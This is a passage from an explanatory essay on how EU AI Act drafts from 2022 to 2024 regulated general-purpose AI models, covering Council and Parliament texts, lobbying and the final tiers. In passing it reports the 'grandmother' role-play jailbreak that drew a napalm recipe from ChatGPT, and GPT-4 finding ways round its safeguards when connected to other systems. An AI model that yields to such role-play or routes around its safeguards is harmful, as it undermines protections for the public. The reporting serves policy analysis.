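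The delay left the adapted requirements without a fixed starting date. If the Commission had missed its deadline or the committee had blocked its draft, developers would have had no high-risk requirements to meet. It is unclear how far the Commission's power to "adapt" the requirements went. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), a press release, said that "certain requirements" would apply, which suggests that the Commission could drop some, but Article 4b did not say so.

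The duty to cooperate could apply before the implementing act was adopted. For the firm with the hiring tool, this was the clearest improvement on the 2021 proposal and its non-binding recital. The firm could now cite an article when it asked the developer about training data. The Commission could adopt a separate implementing act on what information developers had to share.

### Escaping the duties by excluding high-risk uses

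Article 4c exempted a provider from Article 4b if it had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in the instructions or other information accompanying the system. The exclusion had to be made in good faith, and it was invalid if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that learned of misuse also had to take necessary measures against it, proportionate to its scale and seriousness. France's draft had required action only against "statistically significant trends" of misuse, but the Czech presidency removed that phrase as unclear.

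Suppose a developer sells access to a language model through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The customers include the advertising agency, the hiring-tool firm and the company with the exam-grading tool. The developer adds a sentence to its documentation forbidding every use in Annex III and any use as a safety component in a regulated product. Forbidding only recruitment would not be enough, because the clause requires the provider to exclude all high-risk uses.

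The agency can continue to write its shoe advertisements. The other two customers must find another model or break the developer's terms. If the hiring-tool firm keeps using the model, it is still the provider of a high-risk system and has all the usual duties. But it can no longer demand information from the developer, because the developer's duty to cooperate is in Article 4b and ends along with its other duties.

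Whether the exclusion holds depends on what the developer knows and does. If its sales staff approach recruitment software firms, the exclusion is not in good faith. A developer that offers its model through an API normally controls the servers that handle requests, so it may notice a customer submitting thousands of CVs, and it can warn that customer or cut off access. A developer that publishes a model for download usually can do neither, yet Articles 4b and 4c also applied to open source systems.

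The exclusion is harder to apply when a developer has no evidence of misuse by any particular customer. Anyone who sells a capable language model has reason to think that somebody will use it to rank job applicants. If that general knowledge is enough to disqualify a developer, the exclusion almost never applies. A developer could avoid the duties with one sentence in the documentation if only evidence of actual misuse disqualified it. This second reading also gives developers a reason not to look for misuse, because the exclusion removes the duty to monitor a system after sale.

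The Council did not say which reading it meant. *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, proposed wording that would have ruled out the stricter reading. A supplier would have lost the exclusion only if it promoted its system for high-risk uses. A similar test came up again in 2026, in the debate over when a general purpose system counts as high-risk.

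### A definition that covered narrow tools

The general approach defined a general purpose AI system as one that its provider intends "to perform generally applicable functions such as image and speech recognition". The definition also listed audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation as examples. Under the definition, such a system may be used in many contexts and built into many other systems.

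The definition covers a program that turns speech into text, because hospitals, courts and call centres can all use it and other companies can build it into their products. At least some lawyers read the definition this broadly. In December 2022 the law firm DLA Piper's blog, Technology's Legal Edge, gave speech recognition software as an example of a general purpose system. But such a program does only one thing, and its developer can easily state that purpose and measure how often the program gets a word wrong.

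Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues (2022) proposed a different definition in *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems*. According to *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, on the OECD's AI policy website, their definition covers systems that can accomplish, or be adapted to accomplish, "a range of distinct tasks". These must include some tasks that the developer did not intentionally and specifically train the system to do.

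The speech program fails this test because it performs only one task, no matter how many industries use it. An app that bundles a separate translator, speech recogniser and image classifier also fails, because its makers trained each part for its own job. GPT-3 passes. The article also counts MuZero, a game-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as general, but this example is questionable. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so the training method was more general than any single trained copy.

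Three of the working paper's authors were affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The institute had used the phrase "generally applicable functions" a few months earlier in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), which also said that a general purpose system must be able to have several intended and unintended purposes. According to the institute, a program that finds both skin cancer and potholes in images has two quite different intended purposes, and a general purpose system can have many more.

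The proposal to count tasks was an improvement, but it did not say what makes two tasks distinct. Translating from French to German and from French to Polish could be one task or two. A regulator would also need the developer's account of what it had trained the system to do, much as the 2021 proposal relied on the provider's account of the system's purpose. Supporters of counting tasks accepted that their test was qualitative and suggested that measures of task performance could make it more exact. In June 2023 Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, assessed four ways to decide which systems are general purpose.

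The Council's broad definition could have weakened the Act as well as extended it. Under Article 4a, general purpose systems had to comply "only" with Article 4b, apart from the bans, the transparency duties and some voluntary schemes. A company selling speech recognition for asylum interviews might have claimed that its product was general purpose and so exempt from the ordinary high-risk requirements until the Commission had adapted them. An authority would have had a good answer, since the company was selling the product for one specific use, but a narrower definition would have prevented the argument.

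### The dispute over regulating the developer

Business groups objected to covering general purpose systems at all. BusinessEurope, which represents employers' organisations across Europe, said before the December 2022 vote that doing so "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". Bitkom also wrote that covering these systems undermined the risk-based approach. The 2021 proposal assumed that risk depends on use, and on that assumption a regulator cannot judge how risky a model is before it is put to a particular use. Bitkom instead wanted the law to ensure cooperation along the supply chain, so that the company selling the final product could comply.

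BusinessEurope also warned that Europe would lose access to high-risk products that use general purpose AI, and that nobody knew how the rules would affect open source software. It asked for a full impact assessment.

Supporters replied that the final provider often cannot fix a model's flaws. The Future of Life Institute argued that one flaw could affect hundreds of products, citing research that had found anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3. It thought the original developers, mostly large American or Chinese companies, were best placed to assess their systems, and that a single assessment by the developer would spare hundreds of smaller firms the work. It also cited a warning from ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, that small firms might find compliance technically impossible without the developer's help and, even with it, would bear full responsibility for damage with no proper means of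 redress against the developer.

If the model ranks applicants with Muslim names lower, the hiring-tool firm can hide names, filter the answers or train the model further, so the developer is not the only company that can fix the fault. But these measures may miss less obvious signs of religion, and they do nothing for the other products that use the model. The developer can change the model for everyone, though it cannot easily decide what a good ranking looks like for a hospital that needs nurses. Both companies therefore have work to do. The supporters have the better argument on faults in the model, and the business groups have the better argument on faults that appear only in a particular use.

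The Council's text met some of these objections. The duty to cooperate was the mechanism Bitkom preferred, and it gave small firms a claim to information. Covering only systems with possible high-risk uses was meant to keep the rules risk-based, but it excluded few capable language models, since most could rank job applications. In practice the main concession to industry was Article 4c, which exempted developers that forbade high-risk uses. It also made BusinessEurope's fear more realistic, because developers could avoid the duties this way and leave European hiring or exam-marking firms without their models.

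In its covering note and press release, the Council promised a detailed impact assessment, but Article 4b did not require one. Bitkom proposed adding the requirement, and objected to leaving such a central question to the EU's administration. The Future of Life Institute had asked for stricter oversight, with an outside body assessing every general purpose system before sale, but the Council let providers assess their own.

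The institute had also wanted all providers of general purpose systems to assess foreseeable misuse, even those whose systems had no high-risk uses. The Council kept the high-risk list as the test for whether the new duties in Article 4b applied. A model that could help someone design a chemical weapon came under those duties only if it also had a use on that list, such as ranking job applicants, and the duties then concerned that use.

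## ChatGPT and the Parliament's rules for foundation models, 2022 to 2023

ChatGPT appeared too late to influence the Council's general approach, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted a position. In June 2023, Parliament proposed duties for developers of "foundation models", its term for roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. These duties would have applied regardless of how the model was used.

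### A product with no downstream company

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. Until then, lawmakers had mostly argued about how to divide responsibility between a model's developer and the companies that built products on it, but with ChatGPT the developer often supplied the product itself.

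A tenant might ask ChatGPT whether a landlord may keep the deposit and get a made-up rule in reply. OpenAI trained the model, built the chatbot and runs it. The tenant is not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Under the 2021 proposal, OpenAI would have had few duties to the tenant beyond disclosing that the answer came from a machine. Under the Council's version, it could have avoided most of the duties by forbidding high-risk uses.

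In February 2023, the Parliament reportedly considered expanding the high-risk list to include AI-generated text that people could mistake for human writing (Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2023, *ChatGPT and the AI Act*). Taken literally, this addition would have put the advertising agency's running-shoe copy in the same tier as software that ranks job applicants. It also would not have addressed the tenant's problem, which is that the answer is wrong.

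### Scale and open-ended use

Helberger, a legal scholar, and Diakopoulos, who works on communication and computer science, argued that the Act's tiers did not suit generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. These systems are not tied to one setting, and anyone who can write a sentence can use them, so they spread far faster than earlier AI.

They thought the Council's phrase "may be used" led to a bad result on either reading. The duties would come too late if they began only when somebody put a system to a high-risk use, because any bias or unlawfully collected data would already have passed into many other products. If the possibility of such a use was enough, every generative system would be high-risk, which they considered over-regulation. They proposed a separate "general-risk" category with its own duties, including "extraction fairness", which concerns whether developers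 may exploit people's work without their knowledge, permission or payment.

The number of users also made the risks hard to predict. Helberger and Diakopoulos wanted the providers of very large generative models to look regularly for new systemic risks, as the DSA requires of the largest platforms. They preferred this to continually adding uses to Annex III, and they also wanted regulators to examine contract terms. OpenAI already had its own list of "greater risk" uses, including therapy, finance and news, and imposed extra conditions on customers in those fields. In effect, a private company was drawing up its own risk tiers, and the Act set no standard for whether the company's terms were fair.

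The original tiers arguably still work for products sold for a single purpose. The exam-grading tool is high-risk whether or not it runs on a general model. The number of users is also a poor measure of danger, since a hundred million requests for film reviews may do less harm than one request for help with a nerve agent. A general-risk category would therefore need another way to distinguish models, or a student's small text generator would carry the same duties as GPT-4. Helberger and Diakopoulos limited their monitoring duty to "very large" models but did not say how to measure size. Monitoring also suits a chatbot on the developer's own servers much better than a model that people download and run themselves.

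Their argument is strongest for consumers like the tenant, who use no specialised product and whom the tiers barely took into account.

### The Parliament's separate category

The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The adopted text, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defines a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It defines a general purpose AI system separately. Under these definitions, GPT-4 was a foundation model, ChatGPT was a general purpose system built on it, and an exam-marking tool built on the same model could be a single-purpose system.

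A recital excluded pre-trained models made for a narrower set of applications, on the grounds that their behaviour is easier to interpret and predict. A speech recognition program, which the Council's definition covered, would probably not have counted as a foundation model.

The Parliament kept the tiers for finished systems and added to them, for example by putting systems intended to influence elections on the high-risk list. But it stated that the new duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems". It justified these duties by citing the models' complexity and unexpected effects, and downstream providers' lack of control over how developers build them. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the MEP Axel Voss, described the aim as a "holistic value chain" approach. Gstrein and colleagues explain this as dealing with faults such as language bias early in development,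 regardless of the final application.

### Article 28b, duty by duty

Developers had to meet Article 28b's requirements before releasing a foundation model, whether they offered it alone, inside a product or as an online service. The Parliament exempted many open source components from the Act, but not foundation models.

Parliament's rules required the developer of a foundation model to identify and reduce the dangers it could reasonably foresee, whether to the environment, to democracy and the rule of law, or to people's safety, health and fundamental rights. The developer had to do this before and throughout development, using suitable methods such as involving independent experts, and to document any risks it could not remove. This duty was the largest change from the earlier texts. If a developer could foresee that its model might help someone make a chemical weapon, it had to deal with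 that risk even if the model had no use listed in Annex III.

**Data governance.** The developer could use only datasets that it had suitably checked, in particular for inappropriate sources and possible biases. Unlike the 2021 proposal's rule for high-risk systems, Article 28b did not require data to be "free of errors and complete", a standard that no collection of web pages could meet.

The Parliament's text required a foundation model to have "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout its life. Interpretability is how well people can understand why a model produces an output, and corrigibility is how well they can correct it. The developer had to test extensively for these qualities during design and development, and to evaluate the model with independent experts or by other suitable methods.

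**Energy.** The developer had to follow standards for reducing energy use and waste, but only once those standards existed. It also had to build the model so that people could measure the energy and resources it consumed.

**Documentation and quality management.** The developer had to write technical documentation and clear instructions so that downstream providers could meet their own duties, and keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years. It also needed a quality management system, which the Council had not required of general purpose providers. The Parliament did, however, let developers experiment with how to run one.

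The developer had to register the model in an EU database. The entry had to describe the model's data sources, capabilities, limitations, foreseeable risks, computing power, training time, and results on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). The developer also had to explain why it could not reduce any remaining risks.

The Parliament's rules placed extra duties on developers of generative models. These developers had to ensure that people knew they were dealing with an AI system, and build in adequate safeguards against output that broke EU law, without undermining freedom of expression. They also had to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. Companies that specialised somebody else's model for generating content had the same duties.

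Developers would check their own compliance. The Parliament explained that expertise in assessing foundation models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still being developed.

### How this differed from the Council's design

The Parliament wrote the duties into the law and applied them to the model, whereas the Council of the EU had started from possible high-risk uses and left the details to the Commission. In a November 2023 note, the Council described the two designs as focusing on different parts of the supply chain but apparently motivated by the same concerns.

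In the running example, Article 28b would have given the model's developer the same duties even if the advertising agency had been its only customer. The developer could still have forbidden customers to build hiring tools, but that would not have released it from those duties.

The firm with the hiring tool would have gained assistance as well as documentation. When a high-risk system directly incorporated a foundation model, the developer had to give the system's provider any technical access or other help it reasonably needed. If the firm used the model through an API, a recital said that this cooperation should last as long as the service, unless the developer handed over the model and enough information for the firm to manage alone. The Parliament also protected small firms from unfair contract terms imposed by a larger supplier. For instance, a developer could not hold a small firm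 to a clause that gave the developer the sole right to decide whether its own documentation was adequate.

It remained unclear whether a recruiter who pasted applications into ChatGPT would count as the provider of a high-risk system. Anyone who substantially modified a general purpose system so that it became high-risk would become its provider, but it is not obvious that typing a request modifies the system.

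Article 28b also set the same duties for a small laboratory's foundation model as for GPT-4, though the Parliament wanted a new AI Office to track "large training runs", which use computing power above a very high threshold.

### How ten developers scored in June 2023

The day after the vote, four Stanford University researchers published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023). They found 22 requirements for foundation model providers in the Parliament's text and assessed ten developers against the 12 that they could judge from public information. Three of the 12 concerned data, two computing resources, four the model and three its deployment. Each developer could score from 0 to 4 points per requirement, for a maximum of 48. Two of the researchers scored every developer independently, with substantial agreement (a Cohen's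 kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the whole team then settled the final scores.

BLOOM, an open model from the company Hugging Face and the research project BigScience, came first with 36 points. Google's PaLM 2 scored 27, GPT-4 scored 25 and Meta's LLaMA scored 21 (Tech Brew, 2023). AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic each scored less than a quarter of the maximum.

Many developers did badly on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and testing. Few disclosed anything about the copyright status of their training data, and no developer explained why it could not reduce the remaining risks. Klyman told Axios (*Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds*, 2023) that developers often did not disclose how well their safety measures worked, so "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are".

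Scores differed clearly depending on how developers released their models. EleutherAI, a group that publishes its models openly, received 19 of 20 points for disclosing data and computing resources. PaLM 2, which Google kept on its own servers, received 11 of 12 for deployment. Open developers tend to value transparency but have less control over how people use a downloaded model. Companies with closed models can monitor their use but may treat training details as a trade secret or, where they used copyrighted data, as a legal risk.

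Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compliance was feasible. Taking the better of the OpenAI and Hugging Face scores on each requirement gives a total of 42. This shows that, between them, the two were already doing most of what the 12 requirements covered, but not that one company could easily do it all. OpenAI could have described its training data without releasing GPT-4 for download, so the obstacle there was more commercial than technical. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding such details. An open developer would find it harder to match Google on deployment, because it cannot track every copy of its model.

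The scores also measure disclosure more than safety. A developer that tested its model carefully but published nothing would score badly. The researchers wrote the scoring rules themselves and did not offer them as a formal legal interpretation. They left out several of the most substantive requirements because they could not assess them from outside, so they thought their scores understated the difficulty of full compliance. No developer was breaking the law, since the draft was not yet in force. The researchers later added a note that the results reflect only June 2023. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) adds that the research centre behind the study worked extensively with EU legislators in the following months.

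### Unpredictable models and self-reported risks

Boine and Rolnick considered the Parliament's text a significant improvement, but doubted that developers could meet some of its requirements. Nobody can test every possible input in every context, and researchers cannot yet trace in detail how a model turns an input into an output. Developers also keep updating their models, so test results may soon be out of date. They cited a user who got ChatGPT to give a recipe for napalm by asking it to play a late grandmother who used to describe the recipe at bedtime. According to Boine and Rolnick, OpenAI blocks such prompts individually, and users then find new ones.

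Article 28b asked only for an "appropriate" level of predictability, taking account of the state of the art. Crash tests are useful even though carmakers cannot test every road in every weather, but the comparison is limited because ChatGPT also had users who searched for its weak points. Boine and Rolnick had warned that "appropriate" must not come to mean whatever the industry can already manage, and argued that companies should wait to release a system until they have shown it to be safe. The requirement was meaningful and could be met, but its effect depended almost entirely on standards that nobody had written.

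They made a similar objection to benchmarks, arguing that performance depends on the setting. That is a good reason to test the exam-marking tool as well, but not to stop testing the model. Testing whether a model gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent is informative whichever product uses the model.

Boine and Rolnick's third concern was that developers would report the risks of their own models. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning of possible catastrophes within years, while Meta rejected such warnings. Two companies with very similar models might therefore submit very different assessments. Boine and Rolnick feared that the more candid company would reach the market later, so the system would favour riskier models.

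That last step is doubtful because Article 28b did not make developers wait for approval, so a company that registered a long list of risks could release its model as soon as one that registered a short list. But a candid entry might attract investigators or frighten customers, and the Parliament did not strictly require an independent expert to check it. Boine and Rolnick proposed a public database of incidents, a way for victims to report harm, and a channel for whistleblowers to the AI Office, all of which would give authorities evidence that did not come from the developer. They also wanted developers to disclose the patches they make after a user gets around a safeguard. This would reveal how deep a problem goes, but a detailed list might also help the next attacker.

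### Liability instead of risk categories

Article 28b covered only risks that a developer could reasonably foresee. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and two other scholars of law and economics (2023) argued that lawmakers should rely mainly on liability for harm that has already happened. They said that the Act worked backwards from a vast range of possible harms to measures that might prevent them, and that nobody could list the future uses of such a versatile technology. They thought that making companies pay for or correct unlawful results would give the companies a reason to know what data they had used and how to retrain a model.

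They divided responsibility according to how often a company updates a system and where problems with its data come from. "Deployer" here includes a company that offers a product running on another company's model.

| Source of the problem | System deployed once | System continuously updated |
|---|---|---|
| Outside changes or gaps in the data | Developer | Developer |
| People manipulating the system or its data | Deployer | Developer and deployer together |

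The developer of a parking garage's camera system must update it if a country changes the design of its licence plates, but the garage bears the loss if a driver gets in with a fake plate. The developer of the model behind Microsoft's Bing chatbot would be responsible for poor results in languages with little training data, but would share responsibility with the company running the chatbot if users fed it biased material. Kretschmer and colleagues suggested replacing the high-risk rules with a simple joint duty to correct unlawful results quickly, which developers could not pass on to their customers by contract.

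Liability has an advantage for unexpected harms because a court can award damages for a harm that legislators did not list. Under strict liability, the victim also does not have to prove that the company was careless. The advantage is smaller under fault-based rules, where courts usually ask whether the company should have foreseen the harm.

But liability works badly when victims do not know what happened. A rejected applicant may never learn that a model ranked the applications. No company could fully compensate the victims of a large chemical attack, and Kretschmer and colleagues accept that society may prohibit some kinds of AI in advance. The paper's proposed duty to correct results also faces the problem Boine and Rolnick described. Kretschmer and colleagues admit that a developer cannot retrain its model after every complaint, so many corrections would be quick patches.

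The two approaches also depend on each other. To prove that a model caused harm, a victim needs records of its training and tests, which Article 28b would have required developers to keep. Duties before release are hard to replace when harms are severe or hidden. Liability is a useful addition for harms that nobody foresaw, because a risk category is a poor substitute for it in those cases.

### What developers asked for

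Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported from documents obtained by *TIME* that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the Act while publicly calling for stronger controls on AI. One document was a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied*, 2023). Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that deliberately apply AI to a high-risk use.

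The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, wanted lawmakers to divide the duties between a model's original developers and those who adapt it for high-risk uses. It also asked lawmakers to take account of the openness of open source models, which Article 28b did not do.

After reading OpenAI's paper, Sarah Chander of the advocacy group European Digital Rights said that the company "got what they asked for", according to the International Business Times. The Parliament had not classed general purpose AI as high-risk in itself, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts* reports that OpenAI had encouraged a separate category for foundation models. This match does not prove influence, because OpenAI had addressed the paper to the other two institutions, and Helberger and Diakopoulos had recommended a separate category for different reasons. Microsoft and Google also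 did not get the division of duties they wanted, because Article 28b placed binding duties on the developer even if no customer used its model for a high-risk purpose.

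## The compromise of December 2023 and the separate rules for models

When negotiations began, the Council of the EU wanted rules for general-purpose systems that could be used for high-risk purposes, while the European Parliament wanted rules for every foundation model, whatever its use. In December 2023 they agreed on light duties for all general-purpose AI models and heavier duties for the most capable ones.

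### Heavier duties for the strongest models

Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, offered a compromise before the trilogue of 24 October. Some transparency duties would apply to every foundation model and more to "very capable" models, according to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), an industry statement co-signed by the German developer Aleph Alpha. A paper by Google (2023) mentions further requirements for "general purpose AI systems at scale". Google wanted the Act to state only the objective and leave it to voluntary codes or similar forums to settle which models to cover and what their developers should do.

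The Spanish plan addressed a weakness in the Parliament's text, which had set the same duties for a small laboratory's model as for GPT-4. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*, the Parliament gave up its demand for uniform rules and a deal looked close. The plan's stricter duties would have applied mainly to the leading developers, most of them outside Europe.

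### The French, German and Italian resistance

The deal broke down in November. Parliament officials walked out of the talks over an attempt to change course, according to Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023). On 18 November, the German, French and Italian governments set out their position in a non-paper, an informal discussion document.

Italy, France and Germany argued in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) that the risks lie in how people apply AI "rather than in the technology itself". They accepted rules for general purpose systems but opposed two tiers for foundation models. They instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct for model developers. Developers would have to produce a model card, a document describing how a model works, what it can do and its limits. A card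 might give the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), the intended use, and the results of bias studies and security tests. Developers would face no sanctions at first. Lawmakers could add them later, after an observation period and an impact assessment, if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the breaches.

Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* calls this a U-turn. For France it was at least partly one, because the French draft of May 2022 had applied several high-risk requirements directly to general purpose systems. Industry was also divided. A survey of positions from 1 December by Stanford CRFM (2023) noted that the French developer Mistral AI had complained loudly about the burden of compliance, and that developers in the trade association DigitalEurope opposed two tiers.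 The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller firms, wanted duties for foundation models. The split makes sense because companies that build on others' models benefit from rules requiring developers to share information.

Three European governments resisted rules aimed mostly at American companies, and their paper suggests why. They wanted "European players" to emerge in the global race, and any European developer that caught up with the leaders would have entered the upper tier.

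### What each side gained

Spain's draft of 28 November, in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), kept the tiers, replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", and set two numerical tests for the upper tier. A model would enter that tier if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.

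The last trilogue took 37 hours. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, announced the result on 8 December in *The European AI Act is here!* (2023). The negotiators had lowered the training threshold to 10^25 FLOP, which means it covers more models. The number of business users became one of several factors the Commission can weigh, rather than a separate test.

The Parliament got binding duties on the model itself written into the Act. It also won some control over later changes. Spain's draft had let the Commission adjust the thresholds through implementing acts, on which only national representatives vote, but the final Act uses delegated acts, which the Parliament can veto. In return, the Parliament gave up most of Article 28b for ordinary models. Their developers do not have to check datasets for bias, involve independent experts, run a quality management system or register the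 model in a public database.

France, Germany and Italy failed to keep the tiers out of the Act. But the duties for ordinary models were fairly close to the model cards the three governments had offered, with copyright rules added. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The governments also got something like their grace period, because the Commission could not fine model providers until August 2026, a year after the duties began.

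The final Act contains neither the Council's Article 4b nor any similar article. Spain's November draft still had a version of it, under which the provider of a general purpose system that customers could use directly for a high-risk purpose had to meet adapted high-risk requirements. A footnote went further than the Council's earlier text and would have required a provider that wanted to exclude high-risk uses to prevent them by technical means, such as blocking certain prompts, as well as excluding them in the instructions.

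National ambassadors approved the final text on 2 February 2024, ending fears that the three governments would still block it. Gstrein and colleagues report that the Parliament adopted it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The ministers adopted it on 21 May.

### Systems by use, models by capability

The Act now has separate rules for AI systems and for models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the rules for systems "depend on the context of use", while the rules for models apply however the models are used. An exam-grading tool is high-risk because of its purpose, but the model inside it has its own classification, which would be the same if the model were used only to write advertisements.

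Article 3(63) (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of downstream products. The definition applies however the developer releases the model, but not while the developer uses it only for research, development or prototyping before release. It mentions self-supervision as a typical training method but does not require it. In self-supervision, a model learns from raw data without human labels, for example by predicting the next word.

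A recital adds that, as a rule of thumb, a model with at least a billion parameters that learned from a large amount of data in this way should count as general. According to the Commission, a model can qualify even if it handles only text or only images, or if its developer has tuned it to be especially good at a particular task. The definition depends on how many different tasks a model can perform, as Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues had proposed in 2022, but it leaves out their condition that these include some tasks the developer did not train the model for. A program that only turns speech into text, which the Council's 2022 definition covered, would normally not qualify.

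The upper tier depends on high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This standard is relative, so the most advanced model always meets it. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate models of equivalent capability or impact.

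Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

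If a new model can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent, the risk fits the definition well. Weaker models cannot do this, the danger to the public is foreseeable, and any product that runs on the model might pass the ability on. Bias in ranking job applicants fits less well. It affects fundamental rights and can spread to many products, but researchers had already found bias in GPT-3, so it is hard to call the risk specific to the most advanced models.

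Kutterer noticed this problem when she analysed a leaked draft of the deal in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024). She reviewed the risks that OpenAI had listed for GPT-4, from invented facts and bias to weapons and cyberattacks, and found that most had already appeared in smaller predecessors. One newly observed risk came from connecting GPT-4 to other systems, which let it find dangerous alternatives to what its safeguards blocked. Kutterer asked why the draft should leave out known risks that could become systemic later. She called the definitions "tautologically structured" because systemic risk depends on high-impact capabilities, which depend on whatever the leading models can do. She expected developers to exploit the ambiguity by contesting how their models were classified.

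### Duties for every model

The provider of any general-purpose AI model has four main duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*. It must:

- write technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties, while protecting trade secrets;
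- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting the notices by which owners opt out of text and data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

The summary covers more than the Parliament's version, which was limited to copyrighted training data. The list is otherwise much shorter than Article 28b, and it is also shorter than Spain's November draft. That draft would have required every provider to evaluate its model and mark AI-generated output so that machines could detect it. The negotiators moved evaluation to the upper tier and marking to the rules for systems.

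Friedl and Gil Gasiola (2024), in *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, object that the provider of an ordinary model has no duty to reduce the risks it creates, including discrimination, unreliable answers and breaches of privacy. The provider only has to document the model. How much this matters depends on the product. If a company builds a hiring tool on an ordinary model, it must test the tool for bias under the high-risk rules, and the documentation from the model's provider helps. But if the same model runs a general chatbot that invents a rule about a tenant's deposit, neither set of rules requires anyone to make the answers more accurate. The Parliament's text would have required the model's provider to do so.

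### The open-source exemption

Article 53 exempts some open-source models from the duties to provide documentation to authorities and information to downstream companies. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and its provider must publish the parameters and information on the model's architecture and use. The copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory, and the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

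By late November the Council had not agreed on such an exemption, and Spain was still asking the other governments whether they could accept one. The Mozilla Foundation had called for "targeted exceptions" within a tiered law, arguing that open models support competition and research and let outsiders inspect the technology.

The better reason for the exemption is that anyone can inspect an open model by downloading and testing it, but the model's parameters do not show what data the developer trained it on or which tests it failed before release. A firm that builds its hiring tool on an open model therefore has to rely on the public summary and its own experiments for things that the provider of a closed model would have to explain under Article 53. Friedl and Gil Gasiola also warn of "open washing", in which large companies call their models open mainly to profit from the unpaid work of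 outside developers. Article 53 excludes some of these models from the exemption, since a licence that restricts use or distribution does not qualify.

The most capable models are excluded because people who have downloaded a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw their copies. The Commission concludes that developers of such models may need to assess and reduce systemic risks before they publish the parameters.

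### Added duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of the most capable models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, and track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible corrective measures. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

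The duty to assess and mitigate covers risks from the model's development, release and use. Spain's November draft had left out development. The change matters because some harms can occur without a release, for instance if someone steals the model's parameters during training.

The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event involving an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Most of the other terms are vague. The Act does not specify which risks a provider must assess first or what counts as "adequate" cybersecurity, and it leaves these questions largely to the Code of Practice.

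| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream companies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

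### One model and one hiring tool

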